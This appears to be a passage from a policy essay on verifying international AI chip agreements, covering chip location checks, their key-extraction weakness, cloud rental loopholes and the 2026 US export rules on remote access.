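A war over Taiwan would stop most chip production and end the monitoring. Barnett expects a direct conflict between the United States and China to make even basic diplomacy impossible, while giving each side a reason to develop AI faster. Fabs elsewhere could keep supplying one side without inspectors from the other. Spreading production therefore protects the chip supply in a war but does little to keep an agreement on chips in force.

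### Checking where a chip is

If governments can't rely on controlling the fabs, they could have the chips report their own location. In the simplest version, a server sends a chip a coded question and measures how long the answer takes. Signals can't travel faster than light, so the chip must be within this distance of the server:

maximum distance = speed of light × response time ÷ 2

If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometres away and can't be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. The owner can delay the response to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. He thinks a software version is possible soon.

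The main weakness is the secret key that identifies each chip. Anyone who extracts the key can have another device in Singapore answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand a capable government with physical access. In 2024 they thought chips with strong enough protection were at least two years away. A separate security processor in a tamper-proof case might be quicker to develop and could go onto existing chips, but only if inspectors could find those chips.

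Barnett wants location checks that nobody can switch off, so that a chip stops working unless its location can be verified. That would make smuggled chips much less useful, but Ansari argues that many states would refuse to depend on chips that a foreign government could disable. As a partial remedy, *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes that regional organizations such as the African Union or ASEAN help run the checks. It identifies the main obstacle as persuading chip companies such as Nvidia, TSMC, Intel and AMD to take part, rather than the technology.

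Location checks depend more on the number of companies designing AI chips than on the number of fabs. If Nvidia builds the feature into its designs, its chips will have it whether TSMC makes them in Taiwan, Arizona or Kumamoto. The checks are therefore a good substitute for tracking chips after they leave the factory, and they make new fabs in allied countries less of a concern. They can't entirely replace fab inspections, because inspectors still have to confirm that every chip has the feature and that nobody tampered with it during production. They also can't cover chips made without the feature, and Huawei has no reason to include it unless China joins an agreement.

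### Checking who uses it

Even a perfect location check doesn't show who is using a chip. A Chinese company can rent accelerators in Malaysia over the internet, and the chips will correctly report that they are in Malaysia. Barnett's advice makes this limitation more important, because he wants governments to discourage direct sales to small buyers and have them rent from large cloud companies, whose data centres are easier to monitor.

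US controls first addressed purchases. Quartz (2026) described questions about whether Chinese AI companies had used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to get Nvidia's Blackwell chips without the required licences. In May 2026, BIS (2026) reminded exporters that they still needed licences to sell advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies abroad. The guidance covered subsidiaries that bought chips but did not address Chinese companies that only rented them from foreign owners.

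Under the January 2026 US rule on exports of H200 chips to China, a seller must describe how its customer will prevent unauthorized remote access, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The seller must also list intended remote users in China and several other countries.

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is much broader. Morrison Foerster explains that it requires licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. A data centre in Malaysia can therefore need a US licence because of its customers, even if no Chinese company owns any part of it. Chinese AI developers had been using foreign data centres to work with Nvidia chips they could not import, so the rule closes an important gap in the controls.

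Remote-use rules can follow changes in who uses a chip after its sale, which control at the fab can't. They work regardless of where the fab is, as long as US law covers the chip. But they rely on cloud companies to know their customers, and a front company that could deceive TSMC could probably deceive a data centre too. A customer can also divide its work among several cloud companies. Ansari cites a calculation by the research organization RAND that someone could have split the training of BLOOM, an AI model from 2022, into 58 jobs of 10²² FLOP each. Cloud companies would have to share information about their customers to notice such a split.

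The November rule is also no substitute for an international agreement. It restricts Chinese companies but leaves American ones free to train any model, so it gives China no assurance about American AI. It also has no effect on a Chinese company that uses Huawei's chips in a data centre in China. Only China's government could let inspectors count those chips, and the most reliable place to start would be the fabs that make them.
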